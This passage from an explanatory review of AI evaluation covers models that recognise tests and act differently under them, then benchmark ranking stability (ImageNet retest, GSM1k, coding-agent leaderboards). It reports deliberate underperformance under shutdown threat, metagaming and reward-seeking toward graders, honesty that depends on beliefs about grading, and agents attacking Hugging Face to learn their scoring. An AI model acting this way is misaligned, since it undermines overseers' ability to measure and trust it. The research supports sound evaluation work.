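Meta suggests that the model's training data included public discussions of the benchmarks, or that the internal scenarios looked more realistic. The internal evaluations also covered different subjects, flattery and unclear requests, which come up in ordinary conversations, while an instruction to lie looks like a test even to someone who has never seen DeceptionBench. To isolate the effect of publication, Meta would have to compare public questions with new private ones on the same subject.

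Muse Spark recognised tests more often than it said so unprompted. When Meta asked it directly, it identified 33% of a sample of chemical and biological tasks as tests. When it took Meta's chemical and biological evaluations without being asked, it voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of its answers on any one of them. Across all the subjects Meta checked by asking directly, Muse Spark identified 43% of tasks as tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 90%. Gemini's score is hard to interpret because every task in the direct check came from an evaluation, so a model that called everything a test would have scored 100%.

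Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal signals with stated awareness in six open-weight models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. In every model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty benchmark gave no sign of awareness. The probe also barely predicted which replies would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction.

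So few replies mentioned a test that any link would have been hard to detect. Still, a tester can't assume that a model believed the situation was real just because it didn't mention a test. Frequent mentions of being tested can also make results unreliable. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

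Meta compared Muse Spark's answers when it voiced suspicion with its answers when it didn't. Three of the ten evaluations in this comparison showed a significant difference:

| | Suspected a test | Did not | Share of answers with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench: correctly declined to answer | 82% | 57% | 8.5% |
| CharXiv: invented details of a missing image | 14% | 32% | 7.0% |
| IHEval: score for handling conflicting instructions | 87% | 82% | 6.8% |

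Suspicion was associated with better behaviour in all three, but may not have caused it. A model that notices an image is missing has a reason both to suspect a trick and to avoid describing the image. Meta warns about such confounders.

Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have changed the overall scores very little. On AbstentionBench, a gain of about 25 points on 8.5% of the answers raises the average by about 2 points. The effect would be about 1 point on CharXiv and 0.3 on IHEval. These estimates assume that Muse Spark was unaffected whenever it didn't mention a test, which the work by Heidari and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

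Experiments that change how strongly a model suspects a test are better evidence that suspicion affects its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as we would expect if it had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test. However, weakening these features might also make a model worse at noticing real signs of danger.

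Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, with and without an added sentence. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only for a grader, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps both sentences made the requests seem more serious.

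Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how often they complied, and another in which stated awareness had limited influence on behaviour.

An average can also hide opposite effects, because models interpret a test's purpose differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. When the model interpreted a request as a test of instruction-following, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it interpreted the request as a test of its boundaries.

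A model might also do worse on purpose. Meta told Muse Spark that earlier versions had been terminated for showing too much expertise and that it would be shut down if it did the same. Its accuracy on chemical and biological questions fell by an average of 3.6 points, while its general knowledge score didn't change. The drop was significant on only two of six question sets, and the prompt said it was a test, so the model didn't have to recognise that itself. But a safety team that relied on such a score would underestimate the model's knowledge.

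Training a model not to mention tests would not solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are notes on the kind of data a program expects, more often in test-like settings. They then removed every detected mention of a test from the models' reasoning. The gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary settings was still 7 points in one model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the result shows that such behaviour can persist when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, but not how common it is.

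### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can also reason about how its work will be scored without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. OpenAI calls this metagaming. In one example, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would detect its workaround.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that metagaming had increased during a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. Over the same period, the share of alignment evaluations in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. OpenAI suggests that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward in many settings, which would also make reward hacking easier.

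OpenAI says metagaming does no harm in itself. It also didn't reliably improve behaviour. During this training, the model's rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the alignment evaluations, even though metagaming was common in them. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

A model's interest in how it is graded can have serious consequences. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

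Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models do what they believe a grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the team calculated

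$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{grader prefers comprehensions}} - \text{rate}_{\text{grader prefers for-loops}}$$

where each rate is how often that copy used comprehensions. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that always wrote loops the same way would have a gap of zero.

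Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed near zero. The method also gave sensible results on a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

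The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, though it couldn't complete the task without that tool. The late version of o3 was much more honest when it believed that graders reward honesty than when it believed they reward finishing the task. The belief made little difference to the early version's honesty. An honesty score for the late version would therefore depend on what it believed graders reward.

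The versions tested had received no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour might change only a model's beliefs about what graders reward. The model could then score higher on the next honesty test without becoming more honest when nobody is grading it.

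## The ImageNet retest: when rankings survive inaccurate scores

A benchmark with inaccurate scores may still rank models correctly if its bad questions and faulty graders shift every model's score by about the same amount. Similarly, a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone still shows who is heavier. A correct ranking is often all a researcher needs. The best evidence that rankings can survive in this way comes from image recognition, where a team at Berkeley rebuilt the ImageNet test in 2019 and ran the leading models on it.

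### A second ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its main test, a model sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne". For almost ten years, researchers had tried model designs on the same test images and kept the designs that scored higher. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had become better at recognising pictures in general or only the test images.

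They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected new photographs that had been uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, around the same time as the originals. Paid workers looked at 48 candidates at a time and selected those that belonged to a given class. The team then chose ten pictures per class, matching how often workers had selected the original images, and tested more than 60 models on the resulting 10,000 images.

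| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 to 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 to 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the retest, a loss equal to about five years of progress on one measure. The models' ranking hardly changed. PNASNet and NASNet swapped places, but their original scores were only 0.4 points apart.

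### Overfitting or harder pictures

The obvious suspect was overfitting, meaning that researchers had tuned their models to the particular images in the old test. Later models had been through more of this tuning, so their gains should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The scores lay close to the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

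Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If the gains had come mainly from overfitting, that figure would have been well below 1. Chance can't explain the drop either, since it moves a score on 10,000 images by only about one point. The team concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

This argument leaves room for some overfitting. Recht and colleagues accept that reusing the test could have inflated every model's score by the same amount. A slope above 1 is also what we would expect from a harder test, because strong models bunch together near the top of an easy one. The paper offers a simple model of this. If a model has skill $s$, and the difficulty of the pictures has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

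$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the new pictures are harder by just enough to lower AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and equally varied. The formula then predicts that PNASNet would fall from 82.9% to about 73.7%. It actually fell to 72.2%. Even if overfitting caused all of that 1.5-point difference, it would be a small part of PNASNet's 10.7-point drop.

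In the formula, models differ only in $s$, so raising $\mu$ lowers every score without changing the ranking. The ranking can change if models also differ in something else that affects their scores, such as how many of the questions they saw in training.

### How the harder pictures got in

Recht and colleagues also made two easier test sets from the same candidates, using pictures that more of the workers had selected. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new test, 3.2 points lower on one easier set and 2.1 points higher on the other. Although all three sets contained correctly labelled pictures, the choice of pictures moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best neural networks that came after AlexNet.

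Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. The Berkeley team had asked only about ten workers to judge each picture, so a confusing picture that 70% of people would select could sometimes get nine votes out of ten by luck. ImageNet's pictures had already been selected once for clarity, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones, so a Flickr picture with nine votes was more likely to have got them by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every picture to 40 workers, the workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After the researchers corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

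So even a very careful retest produced inaccurate absolute scores, for a reason its makers had missed, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the original test.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested a much bigger change. They built a dataset from noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as possible, then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with the same relative improvements. This is evidence about designs, though, and a buyer usually chooses between models that are already trained.

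ImageNet's ranking was less reliable among the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on improved ones. The two rose together among the weaker half of the models but were less closely related among the best. Several models agreed with the improved labels more often than the original labels did. Past that point, a model can raise its score on the original labels by reproducing their mistakes.

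A stable ranking among models does not extend to comparisons with people. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a simpler image benchmark. In a small experiment with it, people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for models as on the original ones. A claim that a model has reached human level therefore depends on which pictures the test includes.

### GSM1k: new school mathematics problems

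Contamination makes overfitting a more serious worry for language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI repeated the Berkeley exercise for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write new problems without AI help and kept 1,205, which they called GSM1k.

The team used three checks to show that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

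Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, did almost as well as before. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. They had still learned some mathematics, as Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6% but it solved more than half of the new problems.

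Unlike the ImageNet drop, the GSM1k drop was uneven across models, so it could change their ranking. If one model scores 80% with 8 points of inflation and another scores 75% with none, the second would score three points higher on new problems. Zhang and colleagues found that many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k.

### Hardt on when rankings hold

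The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Statistics textbooks advise locking test sets away, but researchers put theirs online and competed on them for years. In theory this should have failed, yet the field progressed. Hardt's explanation, in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), is that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models. Rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't.

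Hardt doesn't think this luck will last. In an essay with the same title, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he describes three ways language models put rankings at risk.

A weaker model may outrank a stronger one because its training included more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which he co-wrote, starts from the observation that benchmarks of similar skills rank models in contradictory ways. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better after a version of this method that needs no separate training data. The method shows which model does best after equal practice, but someone who will use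 a model without further training may prefer the one that is already prepared.

Rankings also become unstable when a benchmark combines many tasks. Suppose a benchmark orders models by average rank, and model A beats model B on the first two of three tasks but loses on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join, finishing behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2 and B takes the lead, though neither model's answers have changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this problem, but tasks with widely spread scores would then count for more.

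The last risk arises when the model under test is at least as good as the model judging it. Researchers can correct a judge model's bias towards its own output with a sample of answers that people have checked. But for such a model, Hardt writes, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of checked answers would.

### The top ten coding agents

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) checked whether current agent benchmarks still rank agents meaningfully. They divided each leaderboard into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the top agent in the tier above.

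In September 2024 the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. By September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, with no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, also had one tier. The ten SWE-bench agents together solved 91% of that benchmark's tasks, so 9% remained unsolved.

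Errors in the tests add to the problem. When other researchers strengthened SWE-bench Verified's tests, the new tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, an agent that scored 78% would drop to about 64%. The share rejected varied between agents by about 2 points, and neighbours on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so the stronger tests could change the ranking. If every agent had lost the same share, the order would have stayed the same, as it nearly did on ImageNet.

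Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose original scores differed. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The correction did help narrow the group statistically tied for first place, from 23 of the top 30 agents to five. However, Dong and colleagues treat the stronger tests as correct and have no per-agent figures for good patches that the tests wrongly rejected.

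### Credit beyond a pass

A pass mark can also hide real differences. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time, compares it with a threshold and discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. On one of them, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but Opus's median speed-up was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the others.

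Raising the pass mark doesn't solve this. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. The top ten models fall into three tiers under its official scoring, but into only one if they are graded pass/fail on whether they match the median human. If the pass mark is raised to the contest winner's score, newer models fall into two tiers, but 89% of older models score zero on every contest.

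Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead:

$$s = G \times \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

$G$ is 1 if the work is valid and 0 if it isn't. $J$ is the measured quantity, $J_{\text{base}}$ a starting point and $J_{\text{ref}}$ an expert's result. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds and an expert gets it down to 5:

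| Agent's result | Pass/fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 7 seconds | 0 | 0.51 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 1 second | 1 | 3 (3.32 before the cap) |
| 1 second, wrong output | 0 | 0 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for each halving of the time, and the cap stops one extreme result from dominating the average. This score restored the three tiers on ALE-Bench.

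The graded score only works on tasks where there is more to measure than pass or fail. That was true of 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but of none of the 30 that Dong and colleagues sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the graded score separated the top models less well than the existing pass marks did. It also can't make up for a bad validity check, because $G$ still depends on that check.

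### Choosing a model and relying on it

A ranking is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a new design beats the old one, or for a company choosing between two tools at the same price. But the ranking is reliable only if the gap between the scores is larger than the errors that differ between the models. For current coding agents, that means treating the top ten as tied and choosing on other grounds, such as cost. Among four tied Terminal-Bench agents, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

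Other decisions depend on how often a model fails. If a company uses PNASNet to sort photographs, the original test implies about 171 errors per thousand and the new test 278. Either figure might justify choosing PNASNet over AlexNet, but the company would need many more staff to correct mistakes at the higher rate. Its own photographs may be easier or harder than both test sets, so it would have to test the model on a sample of them. Whether to let a coding agent merge patches without review also depends on its failure rate, and a first-place leaderboard rank is little help in predicting how many bad patches will get through.

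Safety decisions usually need an absolute estimate too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that AI companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the models' risk. A model can rank last on a test of dangerous knowledge and still know enough to help someone cause serious harm. A comparison would be enough only if the company had good evidence that some other model was safe and the test's errors affected both models in the same way.
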